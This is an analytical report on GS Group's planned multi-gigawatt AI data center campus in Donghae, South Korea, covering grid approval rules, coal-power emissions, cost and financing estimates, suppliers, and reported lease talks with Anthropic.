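| Non-technical | The area's self-sufficiency in power | 10 |
| Non-technical | Economic and social benefit | 10 |
| Non-technical | Fit with electricity policy | 10 |
| Non-technical | Contribution to national policy | 10 |
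| Non-technical | Stability of the project | 5 |

The pass mark is 70 out of 100, but data centers in the Seoul region now need 75. Reviewers also add or subtract up to 15 points depending on how far the project spreads demand around the country. With the full bonus, a project outside the Seoul region would need only 55 ordinary points, while a data center in the Seoul region with the full deduction would need 90. Projects can also earn 5 points for qualifying for support under special laws and 5 for providing a site outside the Seoul region. A project that would make the local voltage unstable fails regardless of its score.

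Donghae should do well on most of the new rules' criteria because it has idle power stations nearby and a place in a presidential programme. But the rules also deduct 5 points for the density of power use, which might count against a plan to put 700 MW on one industrial plot. The data center industry has complained that the higher mark for Seoul unfairly singles it out.

GS completed its assessment before the new rules came into force, but it is unclear whether the assessment covered all 1.2 GW of phase one or only the 100 MW block. The smaller figure seems more likely, because the province and KEPCO had agreed to set up their working group on power supply only six days before 김 reported the completion. This suggests that KEPCO had not yet settled how to deliver 1.2 GW. However, reviewers might have approved the larger amount on condition that KEPCO strengthen the grid first.

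The pilot's totals weakly support the same conclusion. The Electronic Times reports 64 data centers outside the Seoul region with a combined 7 GW, an average of about 110 MW each, and 28 in the Seoul region with 1.9 GW. A 1.2 GW approval for Donghae would have been a sixth of the capacity outside the Seoul region. KEPCO publishes the number and capacity of assessments by region, so the total for Gangwon could settle the question.

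The pilot was much stricter for projects in the Seoul region. Sean, citing the newspaper Money Today and climate ministry data obtained by a lawmaker, reports that 736 data center projects applied for the first technical review between August 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 522 were in the Seoul region. Reviewers found that the grid could not supply 279 of them, and only 10 passed the main review. Many applicants may never have intended to build. *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터* (최, 2026) reports that data centers made up 93% of the capacity in applications, and in September no rule stopped a company from obtaining an approval and leaving it unused.

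Two changes address this problem. The November rules forbid a company from transferring its approval. This could affect GS if it wants to move parts of the campus into separate companies to raise money, unless those companies apply in their own names. The draft decree under the special act would require builders to name a construction date within a year of giving notice. Comments on the draft close on 30 December.

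GS cannot keep the campus within the draft's exemption for sites of up to 50 MW by building it in small stages, because the limit applies to a site's total contracted power after an expansion. Sean reports that the ministries considered a limit of 100 MW, and the climate ministry said that even this would not exempt most of the gigawatt-scale projects.

Large projects would get a faster review instead. Under a planned "fast track", reviewers would take the government's megaprojects first, whatever their size. Projects in special AI data center zones would skip the non-technical part of the assessment. Local governments can apply for such a zone once the act is in force, and the ministry would have 90 days to examine an application. For Donghae, a zone could also bring public money for power lines, roads and energy storage. But a faster review would not add capacity to a line that is already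 full. According to 박, the science ministry also still has to arrange the fast track with the climate ministry.

To qualify for these benefits, a data center must be designed to use no more than 1.5 times its IT load in total power. If GS's 1.2 GW refers to total power, a phase one that meets this limit would have at least 800 MW for computing. The science ministry says a design ratio of 1.5 corresponds to about 1.3 to 1.4 in actual operation.

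### What coal power would mean

A modern coal plant emits roughly 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity. South Korea's average, with its nuclear, gas and renewable power included, is about 0.4 tonnes. At constant full load the campus would cause the following emissions per year:

| Load | Electricity | All from coal | At the grid average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block, 100 MW | 0.9 TWh | 0.7 million tonnes | 0.4 million tonnes |
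| Phase one, 1.2 GW | 10.5 TWh | 8.9 million tonnes | 4.2 million tonnes |
| Full campus, 2.4 GW | 21 TWh | 17.9 million tonnes | 8.4 million tonnes |

South Korea emits nearly 700 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, and a 2.4 GW campus running entirely on coal would add about 2.6% to that. Actual emissions would be lower because the computers will not always be busy. As long as the transmission lines to Seoul are full, the coal column is probably more accurate than the average, even if GS buys its electricity from KEPCO.

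The campus's effect on emissions depends on what would have happened without it. The same data center near Seoul might draw power from gas plants, which emit about half as much as coal plants for the same electricity. Building it in Donghae reduces the need for transmission lines but may lead to more coal being burned. If the campus used nuclear output that would have gone to waste, the extra emissions would be close to zero, but the ordinary PPA rules don't allow a direct contract for nuclear power.

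In September the government presented a plan to end coal power by 2040. *2040년 석탄발전 21기 조기폐지 추진…최대 10기 '안보전원' 검토* (이, 2026) reports that this means closing 21 units between 2037 and 2039, before the end of their design lives. The two Bukpyeong units opened in 2017, and Korean coal plants usually have a design life of about 30 years, so both are probably among the 21. The government may keep up to 10 units as an emergency reserve, partly because of rising demand from AI and chip factories, but these would stand idle in normal times, so a data center could not rely on one for daily supply.

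If phase one opens fully in 2029, the Bukpyeong plant could therefore supply it for about eight to ten years. GS would then need to replace up to 10 TWh a year. One option is to convert the plant. *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists converting ageing coal plants to gas or hydrogen among the government's policies, along with two new nuclear reactors and more renewable power. Switching Bukpyeong to gas would roughly halve its emissions, but there is no public plan to convert it.

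Many of the technology companies that might rent space in Donghae have promised to run on clean electricity. Amazon has been the world's largest corporate buyer of renewable power for five straight years, according to Bizhankook, and Google wants carbon-free energy at every hour of the day. They could still lease computers in Donghae and buy renewable certificates to offset the coal on paper, but this would not meet a commitment like Google's.

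GS has clean power to sell. In April its subsidiary GS Wind Power agreed to supply Naver's data center from a wind farm in Yeongyang, a mountain county south of Donghae. The deal covers about 180 gigawatt-hours a year for 25 years, starting in 2028. Asia Business Daily's *GS Wind Power Signs Onshore Wind PPA Supply Agreement with Naver* reports that GS called it the largest contract of its kind for onshore wind. It would take five such contracts to match the yearly consumption of the first block in Donghae, and 58 to match that of phase one.

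The campus would also need another source of electricity when there is no wind. Renewables produced 10.6% of South Korea's electricity in 2024, compared with an average of 32% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. At constant load, the full campus would use about a third as much electricity as South Korea's renewables produced that year.

Neither GS nor the government has published an estimate of the campus's emissions or a plan to supply it with clean power. More broadly, the government plans to use coal for another decade or so while it builds nuclear and renewable plants and the lines to connect them. GS's published timetable has the whole campus operating by 2030, well before most of that work is likely to be finished.

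## What will it cost, and who pays?

Press reports give three cost figures for the Donghae campus, each covering a different part of the project: 15 trillion won, 30 trillion won and 120 trillion won. 장 reported all three at the groundbreaking and put the 30 trillion in the headline, while The Korea Times summarized the project as worth up to 120 trillion.

| Total | What it covers | Capacity | Where it comes from |
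|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion won | Building phase one | 1.2 GW | GS's regulatory filing, September 2026 |
| 30 trillion won | Building both phases | 2.4 GW | GS's announcements since June 2026 |
| Up to 120 trillion won | Both phases, plus GPUs, memory and other equipment | 2.4 GW | Statements reported since July 2026 |

The 15 trillion won figure is the best documented, since 김 reported it from the September filing. Voltgrid News later called the amounts press estimates, which is fair for the two larger totals but not for this one. Still, the figure is probably rough, because it is exactly half of the 30 trillion won that GS announced in June, as w.media reported. A detailed budget would rarely come to exactly half, especially when GS has not yet said where phase two will be built.

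Equipment accounts for the 90 trillion won difference between 30 trillion and 120 trillion, or three quarters of the total. This part is the least certain, because GS will not need most of the chips for years and nobody knows what they will cost by then. GS may have based it on a rule of thumb that the government also uses. Han reported in June that the government was seeking 1,000 trillion won of investment, including for the 18.4 GW of data centers in the national programme. If all of that went to the data centers, it would come to about 54 billion won per megawatt, close to GS's figure of 50 billion.

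### The cost per megawatt

Dividing cost by capacity makes it possible to compare GS's plan with smaller projects:

Construction only: 15 trillion won ÷ 1,200 MW = 12.5 billion won per MW

With equipment: 120 trillion won ÷ 2,400 MW = 50 billion won per MW

The second figure is about $33 million at the July 2026 exchange rate, or $37 million at the June 2025 rate, when the won was stronger.

For construction alone, GS's estimate is at the upper end of the Korean examples:

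| Project | Cost | Capacity | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS, Donghae, phase one | 15 trillion won | 1,200 MW | 12.5 billion won |
| Yeongdo, Busan | 1 trillion won | 80 MW | 12.5 billion won |
| Goyang, near Seoul | 180 billion won | 20 MW | 9 billion won |
| Samsung SDS, Gumi | 427.3 billion won | 60 MW | 7.1 billion won |
| Paju, near Seoul | 320 billion won | 50 MW | 6.4 billion won |

The Busan project (Asiae, *POSCO E&C Signs MOU for Large-Scale AI Data Center in Yeongdo, Busan*) is the best match because its 1 trillion won is the total project cost. The cheaper projects are weaker matches because their figures leave out some costs. Samsung's budget covers the building and its facilities but not the land, which the company had already bought (Asiae, *SAMSUNG SDS to Build New AI Data Center in Gumi*, 2026). The Goyang and Paju amounts are what GS E&C, the group's construction company,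 receives as the builder. They come from a July note by the brokerage Hana Securities, summarized in Kim (2026), *GS Engineering & Construction Corp Expected to Win Donghae Data Center Contract*. Hana puts the going rate at 9 to 10 billion won per megawatt, although its own figures for Paju work out to much less.

At 9 to 10 billion won per megawatt, the builders of phase one would receive 10.8 to 12 trillion won. That would leave 3 to 4 trillion won for land, design, the grid connection, fees and interest during construction. If GS borrowed 12 trillion won evenly over three years at 5.5%, it would owe about 1 trillion won in interest before the whole phase opened.

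Once the chips are included, GS's plan looks cheap:

| Project | Cost | Capacity | Won per MW | Dollars per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS, Donghae | Up to 120 trillion won | 2,400 MW | 50 billion | $33 million |
| SK and Amazon, Ulsan | 7 trillion won | 103 MW | 68 billion | $50 million |
| Naver, Sejong | $10 billion | 200 MW | 75 billion | $50 million |

(SK's dollar figure uses the exchange rate of June 2025, and the other two conversions use that of July 2026.)

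At SK's cost per megawatt, the Donghae campus would come to about 163 trillion won. At Naver's it would be about 180 trillion.

SK's 7 trillion won figure almost certainly includes the GPUs, though Korea JoongAng Daily did not break it down. At GS's cost per megawatt, a 103 MW building would cost about 1.3 trillion won. That leaves 5.7 trillion won, or 95 million won (about $70,000) for each of SK's 60,000 planned GPUs, which is a believable price for an advanced GPU and its share of the servers and network.

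Much of the gap between GS and the other two could come from how they measure capacity. If GS's 2.4 GW is the total power, the PUE is 1.3, and SK and Naver count only the IT load, GS's cost would be 65 billion won per megawatt of computing, nearly the same as SK's. It is also possible that GS expects discounts on very large orders or left out equipment that SK and Naver counted. Naver is expanding a site it already runs, which should make its project cheaper, so the high figure for Sejong may reflect more expensive chips.

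### Who buys the GPUs?

GS has not said who will pay for the 90 trillion won of equipment, but the wording of the early announcements suggests that it expects others to pay for most of it. *GS건설, 데이터센터가 새 성장축···'동해 프로젝트' 수혜 기대* (박, 2026) calls the 30 trillion won "direct investment" and the 120 trillion won "total investment". The natural reading is that GS and its lenders will finance the buildings and their power and cooling systems, and the companies that use the buildings will provide the computers.

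South Korean data centers usually split ownership of the equipment between the tenant and the operator. In a March presentation on the industry, Samil PwC shows the tenant owning the servers, storage and network equipment. The operator owns the transformers, generators, batteries and cooling, and earns most of its income from rent. This suits large cloud companies, which prefer to choose their own chips and can often buy them on better terms than a new developer.

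GS could also buy GPUs itself, or through a company set up with investors, and rent out computing power. The income per megawatt would be much higher, but so would the risk. Owners typically write off GPUs over five or six years, and the rental price of an old chip falls as better ones arrive. The 120 trillion won therefore pays only for the first set of GPUs. If the last buildings open in 2030, the owner of the GPUs will probably want to replace them around the mid-2030s, when the buildings still have decades of use left.

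Given its income, GS is unlikely to buy most of the chips alone. Even if lenders covered 80% of the 90 trillion won, GS would have to find 18 trillion. Its net income in 2025 was 1.04 trillion won, according to Quartr's *GS Holdings (078930) Q3 2025 earnings summary*.

### Borrowing 12 trillion won

According to 김, GS plans to provide 3 trillion won in equity, about 20% of the cost of phase one. Equity is the owners' own money, which is lost first if a project fails. GS intends to raise the remaining sum, roughly 12 trillion won, through project finance.

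In ordinary corporate borrowing, a company promises to repay a loan from everything it earns. In project finance, the owners set up a separate company that holds one project's land, buildings and contracts. This company takes out the loan and repays it from the project's income. If that income falls short, the lenders can take over the project, but they have little or no claim on the owners' other businesses. A failure in Donghae should therefore not endanger GS's oil refining and retail companies. The lenders' chance of being repaid depends on the contracts the project company holds.

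A 100 MW data center in Donghae is harder to fill than an office building in Seoul because only companies that need a great deal of computing can use it, and its owner must pay interest on the loan even while it is empty. Lenders therefore usually want signed leases first, ideally for ten years or more and from tenants with strong credit. They also look at the price and deadline in the construction contract, the permits and the power supply. They usually release the loan in stages as engineers confirm that the work is done.

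A simple example shows how much depends on the leases. Suppose that GS borrows 12 trillion won at 5.5% and repays it in equal yearly amounts over 15 years:

Yearly payment: about 1.2 trillion won

Banks want a safety margin. If they required income after running costs to be 1.3 times the loan payment, phase one would have to bring in about 1.55 trillion won a year, or 1.3 billion won per megawatt. If rents were set to produce exactly that amount at full occupancy, GS could not cover the payment with more than about 23% of the space empty. The interest rate, term and margin here are illustrative, since GS has published no loan terms.

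GS had named no tenant by the groundbreaking, so it would probably struggle to borrow all 12 trillion won now, but it only needs to fund the first block to begin. At 12.5 billion won per megawatt, that block costs 1.25 trillion won, of which GS would pay 20%, or 250 billion, and borrow the other 1 trillion. Korean lenders have made loans nearly that large. Digital Edge (2025), a data center developer based in Singapore, announced an 800 billion won loan for the second phase of a 96 MW campus near Seoul, and lenders offered far more than it needed. GS could also pay for the whole first block out of its 3 trillion won and borrow later, when it has a finished building and perhaps a tenant to show the banks. That might explain how construction could start before GS had announced a loan. In that case, the groundbreaking would be little evidence that banks are willing to finance the other 1,100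 MW.

GS's planned equity share of 20% is on the low side for a project with no announced tenant. The developers in Busan plan to put in 30%, or 300 billion won, and borrow the other 700 billion. The National AI Computing Center in Haenam has a smaller equity share than GS plans, at 16%, or 400 billion won out of 2.5 trillion. But the state, which is the reason the center exists, is providing part of that equity.

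Low equity leaves the project little room for overruns or delays. If phase one cost 10% more than planned, the extra 1.5 trillion won would equal half of GS's intended contribution, and lenders normally expect the owners to cover overruns. A delay also costs money because interest accumulates while no rent comes in. GS has already pushed phase one back to 2029 without changing the planned cost of 15 trillion won.

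### What 3 trillion won means to GS

이데일리's *㈜GS, 3분기 누적 영업익 4조 넘겼다…전년比 96.8% 증가* (2026) reports that the holding company GS made an operating profit of more than 4 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026, nearly double that of the same period in 2025. Its net profit in the third quarter was 680.4 billion won. GS has until 2029 to spend the 3 trillion won, and at that pace it would earn that much in 13 or 14 months.

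The same sum is nearly three times GS's net income for 2025 and more than five times the 567 billion won it earned in 2024, according to Quartr. Much of this year's increase in profit comes from refining margins, the difference between the price of crude oil and the price of the fuels made from it. *GS, 3분기 영업익 1조2748억원⋯전년 대비 46.43%↑* (설, 2026) reports that lubricants had their best result ever and power generation improved, while petrochemicals lost money for a second quarter in a row. A GS official warned that unstable oil prices and a jump in tanker rates made the fourth quarter uncertain. GS will have to pay for most of phase one from 2027 to 2029, when refining margins may be very different.

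GS also cannot spend all the profit it reports. It owns the refiner GS Caltex jointly with the American oil company Chevron, and it counts its share of the refiner's earnings as profit whether or not the refiner pays the money out. GS's shareholders also expect dividends, which came to about 256 billion won in the 2025 accounts, according to Quartr's summary. The phase one investment equals nearly 12 years of dividends at that level. If GS financed phase two on the same terms, it would need another 3 trillion won.

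Existing creditors have some protection. Quartr reports that GS has many bonds and short-term notes outstanding, with strict limits on how much it can borrow and which assets it can sell. Project finance may not fully avoid these limits, because GS AI Infrastructure's loans will normally appear in the group's consolidated accounts as long as it is a subsidiary, even if lenders have no claim on the parent. Twelve trillion won of new debt could therefore count toward the borrowing limits, depending on how the bond contracts define debt. GS could keep the loans out of its accounts by giving an outside investor control of the project company, but it would also give up most of the profit.

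### Outside investors and the state

Naver has already found outside investors for its expansion in Sejong. In July it announced that Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, would fund up to $9 billion of the $10 billion project and that the AI chip maker Nvidia would invest $1 billion. If Brookfield pays the full amount, Naver will need little or no money of its own. Baxtel reports that Naver and Brookfield signed the financing agreement in October, which met the condition for Nvidia's investment.

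GS has announced nothing comparable for Donghae. Voltgrid News found that reports of the groundbreaking named no financing partner, and no bank has publicly committed to a loan. Naver is in a stronger position to attract money because it already runs a data center on its Sejong site and has a cloud business to use the capacity. It is also seeking less money. The Sejong project would cost about 15 trillion won including chips, the same amount GS needs for the phase one buildings alone.

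The state has put money into other AI data centers but has not announced a grant, loan or shareholding for Donghae. Public bodies are contributing 116 billion won of the 400 billion in equity for the center in Haenam, according to Asiae's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. The contributions went through the National Growth Fund, a government-backed fund for strategic industries. Baxtel also lists government-backed investors in the 40 MW center in Pohang. GS could apply for similar help, and President Lee's promise of full support would make it awkward for the government to refuse. But even an investment ten times the public share in Haenam would cover less than 8% of phase one's construction cost.

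Public support is mostly indirect for now. In July, Gangwon Province promised water and electricity infrastructure, as well as help with permits. This could save GS a lot of money, depending on how much of the grid connection the public sector pays for.

Tax relief might be worth more. When SK launched its project in June 2025, Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the government was considering larger tax credits for investment in AI data centers. A year later, Han reported, the government named AI data centers a national strategic industry, which may make such credits easier to justify. Each percentage point of credit would save 150 billion won on the construction of phase one and up to 900 billion won on the equipment for the full campus, so most of the benefit would go to whoever buys the GPUs.

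### What analysts expect

Analysts at two brokerages wrote favorably about the project over the summer. On 13 August Heungkuk Securities kept its "buy" recommendation on GS and called the group's AI capabilities particularly impressive, according to Asiae's *GS Focused on AI Business Capabilities, Target Price Raised*. Heungkuk argued that GS already has the two kinds of experience a large data center needs, because three of its companies generate power and others have built and run data centers.

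But Heungkuk raised its target price for the shares because of higher profit forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and the increased value of GS's holdings, including its energy subsidiary. Those forecasts were based on refining, lubricants, power and district heating, so the new target is weak evidence about whether Donghae will make money. The 2026 forecast of 5.6 trillion won in operating profit looks hard to reach after the third quarter. GS would need to earn up to 1.6 trillion won in the fourth quarter, compared with 1.27 trillion in the third.

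GS E&C could profit from the campus even if GS never fills it. Hana Securities' analyst expected phase one to bring the company orders worth more than 10 trillion won and raised the target price for its shares by 15.6%. GS E&C has built more than ten data centers since the 2010s. Hana thought the new orders could add to revenue within two to three years, but that estimate assumed the earlier completion dates given in the summer.

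GS E&C would benefit from the work. Its third-quarter operating profit fell 35.7% from a year earlier, to 95.5 billion won, and revenue fell 14.5%, to 2.74 trillion won, according to NewsTomato's *GS건설, 3분기 영업이익 955억원…전년 동기 대비 35.7% 감소* (2026). The main cause was a weak housing market. An order of 10 trillion won would equal nearly a year of revenue at the current rate, but at the third quarter's operating margin of about 3.5%, it would earn only around 350 billion won over several years.

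GS E&C belongs to the group but is not a subsidiary of GS Holdings, and its largest shareholders are members of the founding Huh family. The more GS AI Infrastructure pays under that contract, the more GS E&C's shareholders gain at the expense of GS Holdings' shareholders. Their interests also conflict over who bears the risk of delay. Korean lenders often ask the builder to guarantee that a project will be finished on time, and a guarantee on 1.2 GW would be a heavy burden for GS E&C, which earned less than 100 billion won last quarter. If it declined, the banks would probably ask GS Holdings for more equity or a guarantee of its own, and GS would lose some of the protection that project finance is meant to provide.

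## Who are the partners, and who will use it?

GS has signed memoranda with four outside companies to help equip and run the Donghae campus, but it has not announced a binding supply contract or a tenant. Two days after the groundbreaking, a Korean newspaper reported that Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, was negotiating to become the campus's main tenant. Neither GS nor Anthropic has confirmed this.

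### The suppliers

장 names the four companies and says the agreements are for supplying equipment and designing and operating the data center, but does not say which company will do what. Only the LS Electric agreement has published details.

| Company | Main business | Role in Donghae | Date of memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS Electric | Power equipment | Main power equipment; joint work on direct-current distribution and modular data centers | 10 August 2026 |
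| POSCO | Steel and construction | Not specified | By 28 November 2026 |
| LG Uplus | Telecoms and data centers | Not specified | By 28 November 2026 |
| Honeywell Technologies | Automation and building controls | Not specified | By 28 November 2026 |

Each company's main business suggests what it might do. LG Uplus runs its own data centers and could help operate this one. Honeywell's systems could control the cooling and monitor the buildings. POSCO could supply steel, but its construction company is also involved in the planned data center in Busan, so POSCO may want a larger role.

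김 (2026), in *GS건설, LS일렉과 AI 데이터센터 '직류배전' 협약*, reports that GS E&C's August memorandum with LS Electric covers all the AI data centers GS E&C is building or planning. LS Electric is to deliver the main power equipment on time, which matters because manufacturers of large transformers have had waiting lists of two years or more. But a memorandum normally doesn't bind GS to buy its transformers from LS Electric, or LS Electric to supply them. A supply contract would set the quantity, price and delivery date, with penalties for breaking those terms. GS needs one soon to open the first block by mid-2028.

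Direct-current distribution could save electricity. The grid supplies alternating current, but chips run on direct current. An ordinary data center converts electricity between the two several times before it reaches the chips, and each conversion loses some as heat. With direct-current distribution, the operator converts it once, near where it enters the building. If this saved 3% in phase one, it would free 36 MW, more than a third of the first block's capacity.

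The two companies also plan to exchange know-how on modular data centers, which workers assemble from factory-built sections that already contain much of the power and cooling equipment. This might help GS meet its tight schedule for phase one.

Three of the four suppliers are Korean. That fits GS's aim of expanding the industries that supply data centers with power equipment, cooling and servers, as reported by 유 (2026) in *GS그룹, 동해에 120조원 규모 AI 인프라 착공···1.2GW 데이터센터 첫 삽*. LG Electronics showed President Lee its cooling system at the ceremony but is not on 장's list.

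### The builder

GS E&C will almost certainly build the campus, although its formal role took months to settle. In early July, 박 reported that the company wanted to help develop and operate the project as well as build it. When it signed with LS Electric in August, the extent of its participation was still undecided. By mid-September it was gathering equipment and staff for the work, according to *'15조 규모' 동해 AI데이터센터 온다…GS건설, 시공 앞두고 역량 강화* (박, 2026). Its chief executive, Huh Yoon-hong, attended the groundbreaking, where GS said it was drawing on GS E&C's design and construction skills.

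No contract price is public. South Korean listed companies must disclose large contracts, so an order for even the first block should appear in a regulatory filing. It is also unclear whether GS E&C still hopes to operate the campus or invest in it. Either role would bring steadier income than construction, but GS E&C would share the risk of the buildings standing empty.

GS E&C has plenty of experience building data centers, but not at this size. *GS Construction's 10th Data Center* (Asia Business Daily, January 2024) reported that the company had completed more data centers than any other Korean builder. The ten had a combined floor area of about 400,000 square meters and included Naver's center in Chuncheon, in inland Gangwon. The first block in Donghae is twice the size of GS E&C's project in Paju, and phase one is 24 times the size of the Paju project. If the blocks are similar, crews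 can apply what they learn on the first to the others, but GS E&C will have to manage many sites at once.

### The talks with Anthropic

The Korea Economic Daily reported the talks on 30 November, citing investment banking sources. According to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Reportedly in Talks to Anchor GS's 2.4 GW Donghae Data Center* (2026), which compared several versions of the story, the newspaper said the two sides were negotiating specific terms and were close to a contract. The talks include a period of exclusive negotiating rights. None of the reports gives the amount of capacity, rent, lease length or starting date.

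Accounts differ on whether the companies have signed a letter of intent. An early version of the newspaper's article said the talks had reached that stage, but a later one said only that a contract was near. The next morning, 윤 (2026), in *GS, 앤트로픽 동해 AI 데이터센터 임차 협의에 6%↑*, still reported a letter of intent. Such a letter rarely obliges anyone to sign a lease, but its exclusivity clause usually binds the parties for a few weeks or months. GS is still looking for other large technology companies as tenants, so any exclusivity probably covers only part of the campus.

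GS shares were up almost 7% within half an hour of the market's opening on 1 December. 윤 also quotes an analyst at IBK Securities, who thought a deal would make the later parts of the campus easier to finance and could raise forecasts of GS E&C's revenue for 2027 and 2028.

GS has hired JPMorgan to find tenants and Samil PwC to assess whether the project is viable. GS also wants tenants to invest. 界面's *Anthropic据悉洽谈租赁韩国GS集团的AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a possible joint venture in which GS and its tenants would own and operate the data center together. The Korea Economic Daily's English edition reported that Anthropic might take a stake.

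Anthropic is a believable candidate because it has been leasing so much data center capacity. Financial News' *Anthropic Signs 6.2 Trillion Won AIDC Deal* (2026) reported in August that the company had secured more than 6 GW since January, for about $315 billion. (The deal was for 62 trillion won; the headline misplaces the decimal point.) Phase one in Donghae would be about a fifth of that capacity. Anthropic also wants to depend less on the big cloud companies. Under a strategy called "Anthropic Direct", it contracts for space and GPUs itself, according to Voltgrid News, which cites the Korean newspaper. The strategy is set out in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic does not usually buy the land. 황 (2026), in *앤스로픽 1조달러 돈잔치 ② 데이터센터 건설·전력·냉각 기대주는*, reports that it works through third parties, and GS could be one of them.

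But Anthropic has other options. It looked at sites including Gumi before Donghae. In the five weeks before the Korean report, Voltgrid News also covered Anthropic's talks about a campus in Edmonton, Canada, and about power plant sites in Japan owned by the utility JERA. Neither set of talks had led to a signed deal at the time of Voltgrid's reports. Anthropic could sign deals in all three countries, but it can also use the competition between them to negotiate a lower price.

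A lease with Anthropic might not fully satisfy GS's lenders. Anthropic's contracts run six to ten years, according to Financial News, and a building loan could easily run for 15. Anthropic had also discussed financial support from Google to help secure leases, according to *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, a summary by the news aggregator North Korea Times of a June report by The Information. That suggests some landlords or their banks wanted a stronger guarantor. Anthropic's finances may look different after it lists its shares, but GS's banks could still ask for similar backing.

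The size of the lease matters too. Anthropic leased 460 MW in West Virginia in August. A lease of that size in Donghae would fill the first block and just under a third of the rest of phase one. GS would then need roughly another 460 MW of leases to reach 77% occupancy, the level at which it could cover its loan payments in the previous section's example.

### Renting out space or selling computing

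GS has not announced how it will earn money from the campus. It has three main options:

| Arrangement | What GS sells | Who buys the GPUs | GS's main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting to several tenants | Space with power and cooling | The tenants | Empty space |
| Renting to one large tenant | Buildings made to order | The tenant | The tenant leaves or cannot pay |
| Selling computing time | Use of GPUs | GS or its investors | Prices fall as the chips age |

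The reported plan for a joint venture suggests that the campus would rent space to tenants, the usual model in South Korea. The tenants would pay for the equipment, which makes up three quarters of the budget, and bear the loss in its value when better chips appear. Tenants normally pay for electricity as well. At about 180 won per kilowatt-hour, roughly what Korean industry pays, using one megawatt constantly costs almost 1.6 billion won a year, so even a modest rate increase would matter to them.

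With a single tenant, GS would negotiate one contract, and the banks would examine one company's credit. Voltgrid News reported that KT Cloud has rented all 60 MW of a data center near Seoul owned by Keppel, a Singaporean company. In the United States, Anthropic has arranged for investors to build data centers for it. Macquarie (2026), an Australian financial group, announced in August that its funds and GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds, would own a company that develops the centers and leases them to Anthropic for long periods. But a single tenant's departure can empty a whole campus. Few companies could lease 1.2 GW in its place, and a tenant that knows this can demand a lower rent at renewal.

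The West Virginia deal shows how much revenue selling computing time can bring in. The center's British owner, Nscale, will provide it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems installed. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 6년 임차…62조원 계약*, gives the price as $45 billion, about 62 trillion won, over six years:

62 trillion won ÷ 6 years ÷ 460 MW ≈ 22.5 billion won per MW per year

In the earlier example, GS needed 1.3 billion won per megawatt a year after running costs to satisfy its lenders. Nscale's revenue is about 17 times that, but Nscale must first pay for the chips. Naver's expansion in Sejong, which will use the same generation of chips, costs about 75 billion won per megawatt, including any building work. Nscale's contract would bring in 135 billion won per megawatt over six years. If Nscale's costs match Naver's, that would leave 60 billion for electricity, interest, staff and profit. This could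 be a very good business if the customer pays for all six years and the systems are ready on time.

GS would struggle to do this for the whole of phase one. At Naver's cost it would need 90 trillion won, or 30 times the equity it plans to contribute. It could try the model on the first block, which would cost about 7.5 trillion won, and rent out the rest.

A joint venture would move some of the risk of empty buildings to the tenants, because a tenant that owns part of a building loses money if it leaves, but GS would give up part of the profit. The partners would also have to agree on how to set the rent, since a tenant with a small stake gains more from a low rent than it loses as an owner.

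### Ulsan had Amazon first

SK had its main customer before it started building in Ulsan. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, proposed the project to Amazon on a visit to the United States in June 2024 and met its chief executive, Andy Jassy, three more times before they reached an agreement in March 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK Group breaks ground on AI-only data center in Ulsan* (2025) reports that SK broke ground on 29 August. Amazon Web Services agreed to invest after concluding that SK could build, run and power the center. SK had also named a power supplier, an affiliate that will use gas from another SK company.

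GS had not announced a tenant or a power supplier when it broke ground, but it is not yet late. The negotiations over Ulsan took about nine months. If a tenant for Donghae took as long, counting from when GS announced its plan in June, it would sign around March 2027, more than a year before the first block opens.

The more immediate problem is that GS has started building before any tenant has publicly committed to a design. AI companies often have detailed requirements for cooling and for how much power each rack of servers receives. GS E&C and LS Electric agreed in August to work together on meeting such requirements from global technology companies. GS can reduce the risk of building to the wrong design by putting up the structure first and installing the cooling and power equipment later, but if a tenant signs late, it will have less time to install that equipment.

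Amazon also offers SK a different kind of security than Anthropic could offer GS. Amazon rents computing to many customers, so the Ulsan center does not depend on the success of one company's AI models.

### Is there enough demand?

The strongest doubts about demand concern the whole national plan. 손 (2026) reported in August, in the Pressian news article *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?*, that South Korea had at least 325 data centers in 2024, with an estimated combined capacity of just over 2 GW. The government's target of 18.4 GW is about nine times that. Kim Byung-kwon, head of the Green Transition Institute, an environmental think tank, told 손 that domestic demand would not grow nearly that fast. Kim added that SK and GS did not own enough GPUs to run centers of this size and probably meant to lease the centers to large foreign technology companies.

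The government would probably agree with that last point, because it wants foreign customers. President Lee said in Ulsan a week before the Donghae ceremony that the Ulsan project should be "a catalyst for additional investments from global AI companies", according to The Korea Times' *Lee visits AI data center construction site in Ulsan* (2026). Korea Pro says the government aims to turn investment in data centers into a new source of exports. The first company the press has linked to Donghae is also foreign, as Kim predicted. The disagreement is about whether enough foreign demand will come to South Korea and how much the country will gain from it.

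Domestic demand is growing, but it looks far too small to fill Donghae. Samsung SDS's center in Gumi will serve both Samsung's own companies and outside customers, Nam reports, but it is starting with only 60 MW. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, earned 156 billion won from its AI business in the first quarter of 2025, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Two thirds of that came from data centers, a rate of just over 400 billion won a year. That is about a quarter of the revenue phase one would need in the earlier loan example. The SK Telecom figures are more than a year old, but the gap is large.

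Koreans use AI heavily. When Anthropic (2026) announced the head of its Korean business in May, it said Koreans used Claude at more than 3.5 times the rate expected for the country's population. South Korea has about 0.6% of the world's people, so Koreans would account for a little over 2% of Claude's use. The same share of the 6 GW that Anthropic secured this year is about 130 MW, only slightly more than the first block. This is a crude estimate, because Anthropic also needs computers to train its models, and business customers may be distributed differently from users of the chat service. Even so, a large lease in Donghae would mostly serve people in other countries.

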